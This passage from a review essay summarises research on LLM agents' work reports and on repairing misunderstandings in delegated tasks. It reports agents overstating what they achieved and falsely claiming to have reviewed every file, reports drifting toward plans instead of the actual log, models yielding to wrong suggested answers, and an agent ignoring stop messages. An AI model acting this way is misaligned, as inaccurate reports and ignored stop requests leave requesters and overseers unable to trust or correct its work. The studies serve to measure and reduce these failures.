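Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, gave eight models the same four research and business projects, such as changing the price of a subscription. In each project, a script played the requester and sent 15 messages over three sessions, and the agent could use its tools freely before answering each one. This produced 480 replies. The agents wrote a quarter of them without using any tools, so those are answers rather than reports of work.

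A reply failed if it relied on something the requester couldn't know, was in the wrong language or did not answer the request. Another language model, the reader, took the requester's place. It saw the requester's messages and files and the agent's earlier replies, but none of the agent's private context. It worked in two steps:

1. It listed the questions that the requester would need answered to understand the reply, such as "Which paper or reference does R03 refer to?"
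2. It looked for each answer in the reply and the earlier material, and had to quote the passage that gave it. A question without a quotable answer counted as a gap, and one gap was enough to fail the reply.

Five annotators with research backgrounds judged 300 replies from the same limited view. The reader agreed with the majority on 82% of the replies, about as well as the annotators matched one another. It was somewhat strict, failing 34 of the 109 replies that most annotators passed and passing 20 of the 191 that most failed. But the gaps it found usually mattered to the annotators. The majority failed 26% of replies in which the reader found no gap, 71% of those with one and 94% of those with two or more.

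Of the 480 replies, 258 failed (54%). The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. The rate was 48% for replies written without tools, 40% after one or two rounds of tool use, and 70% after three or more. Part of that rise comes from the mix of models, because the two with the highest failure rates also did the most work before replying. But six of the eight models failed more often after three or more rounds than without tools, including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate rose from 20% to 54%.

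A failed reply could have several faults, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Example from the replies | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Points to material the requester has not seen | "R03", a paper in an index that only the agent had searched | 46.1% |
| Uses a label the agent coined | "crn_hierbm25_L" | 42.2% |
| Does not answer the request | A list of changes without the result | 28.3% |
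| Leaves a technical term unexplained | "CUPED adjustment", a statistical method | 23.6% |
| Is in the wrong language | An English reply to a Chinese request | 6.6% |
| Omits necessary background | A comparison of 80.2 and 76.0 without the sample size | 1.6% |

### From the agent's notes to the report

One requester asked how a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, could answer questions about long documents nearly as well as a large one. Claude Opus 5 made 41 tool calls to search an index of papers, read ten of them, run 22 simulated studies and write notes. The notes included the setting "reader_size: 70B", which appears to mean a model with 70 billion parameters.

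The agent then mentioned the setting in its reply, writing that "when I passed reader_size: 70B it was silently ignored". The requester, who had asked about a 7-billion-parameter model, could not tell where the 70 had come from or whether it affected the results. The reply also cited two papers as "R07" and "R09", the numbers the index had returned them under. The agent could look up these numbers, but the requester had never seen the index.

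Jiang and colleagues searched the agents' working histories to find where each of 198 coined labels first appeared. Of these labels, 24.2% first appeared in a file the agent had written, 23.2% in documents it had written in an earlier session and reloaded, and 5.6% in its instructions to a tool. The rest first appeared elsewhere, sometimes in the reply itself.

Notes help an agent continue after context compaction, but they also preserve the labels it made up. When the agent rereads a label in its notes, little reminds it that the requester has never seen that label. All the agents in this study had instructions to keep a notes file, so agents that keep fewer notes might carry over fewer labels.

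GPT-5.6 Sol had the same instructions, but none of its 18 failed replies contained a coined label. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the work does not make such labels unavoidable. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Sol typically did one round of tool use before replying, while Opus 5 did five, so Sol had less opportunity to develop its own vocabulary.

### Ways to make reports usable

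Jiang and colleagues then took 256 points where an agent had replied, kept the earlier work fixed, and had the reply written in different ways. In one version, they told the agent that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies. In another, they also listed what the reply must contain: an answer to the latest message first, then what the agent did, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence, and a definition of every name the user had not seen.

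| How the reply was written | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 52% | 1.41 |
| With a notice about what the user had seen | 50% | 1.34 |
| With the list of requirements | 43% | 1.07 |
| In a new conversation, from the full work record | 47% | 1.37 |
| In a new conversation, from a list of results | 49% | 1.45 |
| In a new conversation, from the full work record with the requirements | 42% | 1.16 |
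| Rewritten by a second model under the requirements | 36% | 1.13 |

Failures clearly fell only with the versions that used the requirements. The notice had no measurable effect, although the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 11 percentage points.

The second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had the agent's full work record, so it could replace a private name with what the name meant. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that "read_file truncates at ~8k characters", and the rewrite referred to "the file-viewing tool" instead. Five people judged the originals and rewrites at 83 of these points without knowing which was which. On average, 52% of the judges failed the original reply, compared with 32% for the rewrite.

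Although rewriting can easily introduce mistakes, the rewrites also contained fewer errors and omissions than the originals, according to a model that compared them with the work record. More than a third of the rewrites still failed.

Choosing among several drafts might help further. In a separate test, a small open model wrote 16 drafts of each reply under the requirements. A single draft was usable 52% of the time, and at least one of four drafts was usable 84% of the time. Software would need to pick out the usable draft, and would reach 84% only if it always picked correctly.

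### Why knowing the audience is not enough

The notice specified who would read the reply, but not which words that person wouldn't understand. To use it, the agent had to work out whether the user had already seen each name in its draft. The requirement to define unseen names made that check explicit.

People have a similar difficulty. Horton and Keysar's speakers knew what their listeners could see but failed to take it into account when hurried. The tangram pairs also settled on names that nobody else would understand, but the matcher had accepted "the ice skater" before the director came to rely on it. An agent working overnight can coin a name and use it dozens of times without presenting it to the requester. In the agent's working history, that name looks much like one the requester has accepted.

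This may also explain why a new conversation helped so little on its own. The agent no longer had its working history, but the record or list of results it received probably contained the same private names.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of its position. The notice was in the general instructions at the start, while the requirements came just before the agent wrote its reply. The notice might have worked better there.

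Anthropic's advice to developers combines the two approaches. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after many tool calls the model can write text that is hard to follow, with "references to thinking the user never saw". It suggests telling the model that its final message is the reader's first look at the work, and asking it to open with the outcome, write complete sentences and avoid labels it made up earlier. Anthropic gives no figures for how well this works, and its *Prompting best practices* still lists final reports among the topics on which the newer Claude Fable 5.2 needs its own guidance.

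### What a scripted requester leaves out

All eight models received the same scripted requests, so their results can be compared. But the script did not react to the agent's replies. A real requester could ask "What is R07?" and understand the name from then on. The failure rates therefore measure how often a reply cannot be understood on first reading. This matters most when the requester has no time to wait for an explanation, such as just before a meeting.

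A gap may also be harmless. Someone deciding whether to raise a price, for example, may not care which paper the agent cited. The annotators judged whether they could understand and use each reply, but they had no decision to make and nothing at stake. They were also reading about other people's projects. Requesters know more about their own projects, which would help them with technical terms and missing background, but not with a label the agent had just invented.

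### Whether the report is true

A requester can understand every word of a report and still be misled. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the SWE-chat collection against the records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. Developers' complaints had already shown that inaccurate reports are common, but this figure also includes reports with errors that no developer noticed.

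Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a developer challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what the work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The developer discovered the mistake because the page for the requested change still showed conflicts.

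Another agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct number was 10. The developer noticed the error because the jump looked odd. Both reports were readable, so they would have passed a test that checked only usability.

### What reports leave out

A report can also mislead without saying anything false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, for example to look for security flaws in a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this standard, 68% of 1,140 reviews missed at least one file.

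In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything. It didn't mention the gap in another 28%, and admitted it in only 20%. Models went wrong in different ways. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 54. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 of 61 and admitted the gap in the other 25. Counting only false claims would make Grok's reports look far more dependable than they were.

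The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but they warned the requester that someone needed to look further. The researchers made these jobs demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the problem, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

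A complete report doesn't have to list every action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and found that a typical session had 59 actions, while the final report made four claims. On average, reports referred to about one action in eleven. A requester is unlikely to want to read about any of the others unless it affected the result.

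Their more worrying finding concerns agents that depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan (P), the log of actions (L) and the report (R) to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then measured how far the agent had departed from its plan, and whether the report resembled the plan more than the log:

Departure = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

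Drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Suppose the sales agent plans to read the records, write the totals and run a check. It skips only the check, then reports all three steps. Its departure is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All three reported steps are in the plan, but only two are in the log, so the drift is also 0.33.

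Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero. When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to match the log more closely than the plan. The further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may arise because both measures depend on the same log, though it held after the researchers controlled for sequence length. The categories are too broad to show that any particular claim was false.

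If the pattern holds for delegated work, it would be a particular problem for a requester who approved a plan the evening before. A report that still follows the plan matches what they expect, so they have little reason to question it.

### Progress reports

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents could correctly report a one-word status while handling telephone and internet problems for simulated customers. Every message had to end with a tag showing whether the agent was gathering information, about to act, partly finished or done. The researchers worked out the right tag from the state of the customer's account and equipment.

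GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag in at least 90% of cases before acting and at least 87% after finishing, but in no more than 12% while the work was under way. Among the models that did worst at this middle stage, most of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed. Once the researchers removed some extra formatting around GPT-6 Astra's replies, the model was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it tended to report that work remained.

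These agents mostly understated their progress, while the agents that reviewed files overstated theirs. Some of the caution at the end may have been reasonable, because an agent might not consider a problem solved until the customer confirms it. In a second set of scripted tasks, models often left out the status or took another action instead of reporting. Reminders helped by at most 9.3 percentage points, much less than the shortfall in most models. A requester who sees "in progress" at midnight therefore can't be sure the agent is still working, or that a task reported as "done" is finished.

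### Checking a report against the work

The agent can do some of this checking before it reports. Anthropic recommends telling Claude Fable 5 to compare each claim with a tool result and to say when something is unverified. Anthropic says this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its own tests, though it doesn't publish the numbers. When Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews.

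Another model can also check the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compared each claim with the record of the work. It found 87% of the claims human annotators labelled unfaithful, compared with 60% for the same model given only a simple request. About one in eleven of the claims the detector flagged was a false alarm.

Showing requesters more of the work does not always make them better at spotting mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that an interface for finding errors increased people's confidence more than their accuracy, according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Shorter summaries of an agent's steps gave people less to read but encouraged them to rely on the agent too much.

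Even a link to the evidence may not show the requester what the agent saw. *HANSEL* (2026), which is about checking a web agent's work afterwards, describes an agent that sorts search results by price and filters them by location. A user who follows the agent's link may see the page without those settings and have to recreate them. The sales agent could avoid this problem by saving the exact records it counted for each total with the report, so that the requester can open them.

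## How misunderstandings are repaired after work has begun

In conversation, a repair usually has to change only what the listener thinks the speaker meant, but once an agent has acted on a misunderstanding, the work has to change as well. When the requester opens the sales report in the morning and sees that the first quarter ends in March, saying "I meant fiscal quarters" is enough to correct the agent's understanding. The totals, the chart and the written summary still use calendar quarters, and someone has to find and change them.

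### Four ways to repair delegated work

A requester who notices a misunderstanding can amend the task while the agent is still working, reject the finished result, take over the work, or start again. The table shows how these options apply to the sales report.

| Repair | What the requester must notice | What they must say | What someone must undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the running task | That they left out "fiscal", or that a progress message mentions January | "Use fiscal quarters, starting in February" | Any totals so far, and any plan or notes that use calendar quarters |
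| Reject the finished result | That the first quarter ends in March | Which dates are wrong and what they should be | Every total, the chart, the sentences based on them, and any copies that other people have |
| Take over | The wrong dates, and how the spreadsheet produces the totals | Nothing, unless the agent will use the file again | The parts of the agent's work that the requester replaces |
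| Start again | That the existing work is not worth saving | The whole request, with the missing detail | The old files, and any saved notes that a new session would read |

Amending a task and rejecting a result both resemble third-turn repair in conversation. They differ mainly in how much work the agent has already done. Taking over the work spares the requester an explanation, but it can create a new gap in common ground. If the requester fixes the dates by hand and later asks for another chart, the agent may rebuild the totals from its own notes and return to calendar quarters.

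Some of an agent's work is much easier to undo than the rest, even when the requester's correction is the same short sentence. The agent can recalculate totals in seconds. It can restore a file it overwrote only if a copy exists. If it has already emailed a report to regional managers, it can send a correction, but it can't make them forget the first version or find out who has used it.

A mistake is also harder to question after it has passed through several people or agents. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without specifying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the ministry should carry it out. The ministry's own assistant reads the letter as an order, and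 the minister takes the lack of hedging in the summary as a sign of urgency. By then, the minister can't see that the original request was ambiguous. A less dramatic example would be a manager copying the wrong sales totals into next year's budget.

### Repair with earlier chatbots

Research on repairing misunderstandings with chatbots began with limited systems. Many chatbots of the 2010s matched each message to one task on a fixed list. In an example from *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a customer wants to add their daughter to a credit card, and the bank's chatbot treats the message as a request to add a new card.

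Ashktorab and colleagues compared eight things a chatbot could do when it was unsure what the user meant. It could carry on with its best guess, ask the user to try again, ask whether its guess was right, offer several options, or pass the user to a human. The other three options were ways of explaining the problem by pointing out words that the chatbot had relied on or failed to recognise. The researchers showed 203 people pairs of scripted conversations and asked which chatbot they preferred.

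People liked it best when the chatbot offered a choice of options. They said this was quicker, needed less typing and made the chatbot seem more intelligent. Passing the user to a human ranked last when the user's next attempt succeeded, but second when it failed. Carrying on with a guess was generally unpopular, and some participants found it rude. These results reflect people's preferences about scenarios they read. They don't show which strategy repaired the most misunderstandings, because the user typed the same second message in every version of a scenario.

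Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, studied when people try to repair a misunderstanding. Everyone in their experiment talked to Cleverbot, a chatbot made for casual conversation. Some read its replies on a screen, while others heard a person repeat them aloud. The researchers told some participants in advance that a machine would produce the replies and did not tell the others.

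Participants were less likely to start a repair when they read the replies on a screen, and also when they knew the words came from a machine. They worked hardest at mutual understanding when they faced a person and believed the words were that person's own. A requester who types to an agent reads its replies on a screen and knows they come from a machine.

Abbaschian treats this as a reason to expect less repair as AI systems handle more communication. That may be right, but casual talk with Cleverbot is weak evidence about delegated work. Participants had little to gain from being understood by Cleverbot, whereas the requester needs the right sales figures. Current models can also act on a correction in the requester's own words, so correcting them is more likely to be worthwhile.

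Knowing when to start a repair has become harder. The strategies that Ashktorab and colleagues studied apply after a chatbot's confidence has fallen below a threshold. An agent that mistakenly reads "quarterly" as calendar quarters may stay above that threshold, and it can produce a complete and plausible report. An older chatbot that asked "Sorry, what did you mean?" at least alerted the user that something had gone wrong.

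### What people do now in chat

People often try to repair their conversations with current chatbots. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The study excluded Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a language model label the conversations and gave the researchers only grouped results.

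The study found friction, meaning anything that slowed or blocked the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user left something out and Claude then misread the request. In another 18.8%, the only cause was an underspecified request. Claude's limits and false statements accounted for most of the rest.

Users attempted a direct repair in 49.7% of the conversations with friction. The researchers use "repair" broadly to include pasting in a document that Claude could not open as well as correcting a misunderstanding. Users reworded their request in 22.3% and restarted within the same conversation in 0.8%. The last figure leaves out anyone who opened a new chat. Shaikh and colleagues did count new sessions with the same request, and found them far more often in WildChat.

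Friction ended productively in 61.8% of repair cases and in 67.1% of cases where users tried to resolve an ambiguity, for instance by asking a question. The rate was higher for some specific moves, including challenging the model's reasoning (81.5%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rewording tended to do worse. When users changed only the language of a request, 19.8% of cases ended unproductively, compared with 40.4% when they reworded a request after removing an image.

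The difference in outcomes could come from how easy the problem was to diagnose, so these figures don't show that direct repair works better than rewording. A user who writes "the first quarter should end in April" has already worked out what is wrong, while a user who rephrases the whole request may not know. A conversation could also count as "productive" without completing the task, since the term means only that the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. The researchers checked the labels only lightly, adjusting the model's instructions for each label until the model agreed with them on ten sample conversations.

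Some users left the repair to Claude, giving only short commands or vague complaints. In live chat, that may add only one more message. But a requester who writes "these numbers look wrong, please fix" and leaves again could return the next morning to find sums that are correct but still cover the wrong months.

*Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) offers some evidence about what makes a correction effective. It examines 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI. In one, the founder of a company that makes a tool for sketching interfaces failed to get the screen he wanted with six written prompts, then attached a sketch and got a satisfactory result within two more.

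Sato doubts that being a picture is what made the sketch helpful. In the clearest comparisons in the accounts, the AI took up a correction at once when the correction stated something that could be checked against the next result, whether in words, code or a drawing. For the sales report, such a correction would be "the first quarter must run from 1 February to 30 April" rather than "the dates seem off". The evidence is thin, because it rests on people's recollections and Sato classified each attempt already knowing how it had turned out.

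### How models respond to correction

A good partner should accept a justified correction and resist a mistaken one. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested whether five models could do both. They gave each model 2,511 answerable maths problems and 2,600 unanswerable ones, most of which lacked a necessary fact or made no sense.

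After each answer, right or wrong, they tried three follow-ups in separate runs: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer named, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems. The table covers the problems that had an answer, and the ranges show how results varied across the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it put right |
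|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a smaller version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely gave up a right answer, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers but also gave up many right ones. Claude's percentages for wrong answers come from only about 50 problems, because it got nearly all of the rest right.

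Mistral kept 63.8% of its right answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 92.2% when the question named the answer in doubt. It also corrected the most mistakes with the second wording. The other models showed no comparable pattern, so a requester can't assume that a way of correcting one model will work for another.

On the problems with no answer, suggesting the number 36 misled some models badly. Claude gave 36 as the answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 problems, while GPT-4o gave it hardly more often than without the suggestion.

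All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exchanges were short, dealt with arithmetic, and tested only corrections of fact. The requester can be wrong about April's sales, so the agent should check the records before changing that total. But the requester decides what they meant by "quarterly", so an agent would be wrong to defend calendar quarters as firmly as GPT-4o defended its sums. Lachenmaier and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether models can distinguish a correction of fact from a correction of meaning.

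Corrections also add turns to a conversation, and models tend to do worse when a request is spread over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which Sato summarises, Laban and colleagues split the instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had simulated users supply them one at a time. Performance fell by 39% on average, mostly because the models became less reliable, though they also lost a little ability.

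The simulated users gave their requests in pieces by a fixed procedure and didn't react to mistakes as a person would, so their messages weren't quite the same as repairs. The result still suggests caution about correcting an agent bit by bit, since its early work may rest on an incomplete version of the task. A requester who has sent three corrections might do better to write out the whole request as it now stands.

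A correction can also be lost after it succeeds. In some of the accounts that Sato studied, the AI fixed something and then undid the fix while working on another request. The people who wrote the accounts blamed the way a model regenerates its work. Sato tested that explanation in isolation by setting a condition, making an unrelated request and then checking whether the condition still held. It did in all 15 trials that gave a clear result, so a single rewrite does not seem enough to explain the problem. However, each trial had only three messages, which is a milder test than a night's work, where context compaction could also remove the correction.

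### Changing a task while it runs

When a user amends a request partway through a task, the amendment tests whether the agent can correct its work as well as its interpretation. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with 165 web tasks, such as shopping, finding routes and managing an online store. They had a model rewrite each request so that it lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included an unnecessary condition. A simulated user then sent a correction, normally at the point where an uninterrupted run would have been 60% complete.

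The table gives the share of tasks that the strongest and weakest of the six models completed, calculated from the paper's case counts. "Without" means the agent never got the message, though the researchers still judged it by the corrected request. The sales messages are invented.

| Change | Example for the sales report | Claude Opus 4.5 without | Claude Opus 4.5 with | Mistral Large 3 without | Mistral Large 3 with |
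|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | "Show refunds separately" | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Corrects a mistake | "I meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones" | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Removes a condition | "You don't need to split it by region" | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Both models used the new information, but Opus used it much more successfully. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message, so the agents usually adapted quickly or not at all. Opus failed nearly half of the tasks after a correction, but some of those may have been too hard for it even with the right request from the beginning. Zou and colleagues don't report how often the agents would have succeeded in that case.

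An agent can acknowledge a correction and still not carry it out. In one example, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After the agent had entered a starting point, the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, also in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" box, so it reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the box and had the map recalculate both routes before answering.

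The sales agent could make the same mistake by relabelling the first quarter "February to April" without recalculating its total. The agent's message "Done, the report now uses fiscal quarters" would be poor evidence that the repair had worked, unless the report also showed the dates of the sales included in each new total.

Opus completed 57% of tasks when the correction came four-fifths of the way through, compared with 47% when it came a fifth of the way through. Late corrections may have worked well because an agent can often fix a web search or a route by changing one setting, which is not true of a report that other people have already received. Gulati and colleagues found that late answers about a missing goal were much less useful on some office and software tasks.

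Several corrections seem to be harder to handle than one. In another version of the test, the original request was wrong in several ways, and the user corrected it in up to three messages. Opus completed 42% of tasks after all three, compared with 52–55% after a single message. The two tests used different messages, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the drop that Laban and colleagues found.

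These models are from 2025. The simulated user always sent the right message at the set time, but a real requester has to notice the problem first, and the agent has to read the message before continuing. In the OpenClaw case, three messages telling the agent to stop had no effect.

Collaborative Gym, an open framework from 2024 that Zou and colleagues describe, lets a person and an agent message each other at any time, without taking turns, while they plan a trip, analyse a table or write up related research. It scores both how the two work together and what they produce. This is closer than ordinary chat to amending a task as it runs, but it still involves a person who is present and taking part.

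### Going back to an earlier point

Rolling back means returning the work to an earlier state and continuing from there. If the sales agent saved a copy after collecting the records but before grouping them, the requester could go back to that copy, keep the records and specify fiscal quarters.

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built for correcting a team of agents after work has begun. It saves the agents' state before each message they exchange, so a person can return to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. The tool shows the old and new attempts side by side.

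Eight people at Microsoft each spent half an hour using the tool to correct a failed attempt at a research question. One question was how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. The participants received a list of errors that other people had found, so they didn't have to diagnose the failure from scratch.

They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling an agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row instead of asking it to find the right player. Five simplified an instruction, and the other five changed the plan. Many of these repairs supplied a detail that an earlier instruction had left out, although here the vague instructions came from another agent.

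Participants rated the ability to go back and edit messages 4.9 out of 5 on average, but only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning. One told the agents to try writing code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified an instruction. Two successes can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a repair should go back to where the misunderstanding began. An edit near the end leaves the agents with a long history that still reflects the misunderstanding.

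Finding the place to edit takes time. The two failed attempts contained 71 and 90 messages. In an earlier part of the study, six other people read for about ten minutes on average before trying an edit. Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked, because a model may respond differently the second time even if nothing has changed.

Rolling back can restore only what the software has saved. For web pages, the tool saved the address and scroll position, which was usually enough for the agent to continue. Epperson and colleagues point out that no such tool can unsend an email, so irreversible actions need safeguards before the agent takes them.

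These participants worked with 2024 models, and most had some experience building agents. Someone who asked for a sales report might find 90 messages between agents much harder to follow.

### Correcting, rolling back or starting again

Correcting an agent partway through a task keeps everything it has learned and produced, including work based on the misunderstanding. This works well when the requester can name the mistake and the agent can find everything it affected. For example, if an agent used the wrong type of quarter in a report and misses some figures when correcting it, the report may mix fiscal and calendar quarters. That could be harder to spot than a report that is wrong throughout.

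Rolling back removes both the later work and the later conversation, so the agent is less likely to return to its old interpretation. It also discards anything useful in them. Suppose the agent chose the wrong quarters, and the requester then settled how to treat refunds. Rolling back to the choice of quarters would erase that agreement too, and the requester would have to remember to make it again.

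Starting a new session has the same drawback on a larger scale. It removes the old misunderstandings, but also every preference and condition the requester mentioned along the way, unless those are in the new request or a saved file. A saved file can also bring the old mistake back. The new session may have to rediscover what the old one had learned, as the successors in KC and Budathoki's tests did.

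People sometimes start again because they don't know what else to do. One person in Sato's collection, who had never programmed before, rebuilt an application three times because she could not read the code well enough to see what had broken. Restarting let her avoid diagnosing the problem, but it gave her no way to prevent it from happening again.

Shao and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, and Epperson and colleagues did not compare the three methods on the same misunderstandings, and none of them studied a requester who had been away while the agent worked. Absence changes how much effort a repair takes. Someone who watched the work may remember where it went wrong, while someone who comes back in the morning has to find the mistake in a record they have never seen. If each attempt at repair takes another night, they may also prefer to restart the work completely rather than risk a partial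 correction.

An agent could make these choices easier by saving a copy of its work whenever it resolves an important ambiguity without asking, and listing those decisions in its report. For example, the requester might see "grouped sales by calendar quarter" next to an option to go back and use fiscal quarters instead. People liked being offered a choice of options by older chatbots, and this would offer one after the work instead of before. It would help only with ambiguities the agent had noticed.

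For the sales report, a correction is probably enough, because the collected records are sound and only the grouping is wrong. If the agent had also overwritten the original records, it would have to restore them first, or it would calculate the new totals from damaged data. Starting again would make sense if the agent had used another company's records from the beginning, since little of its work would be worth keeping.
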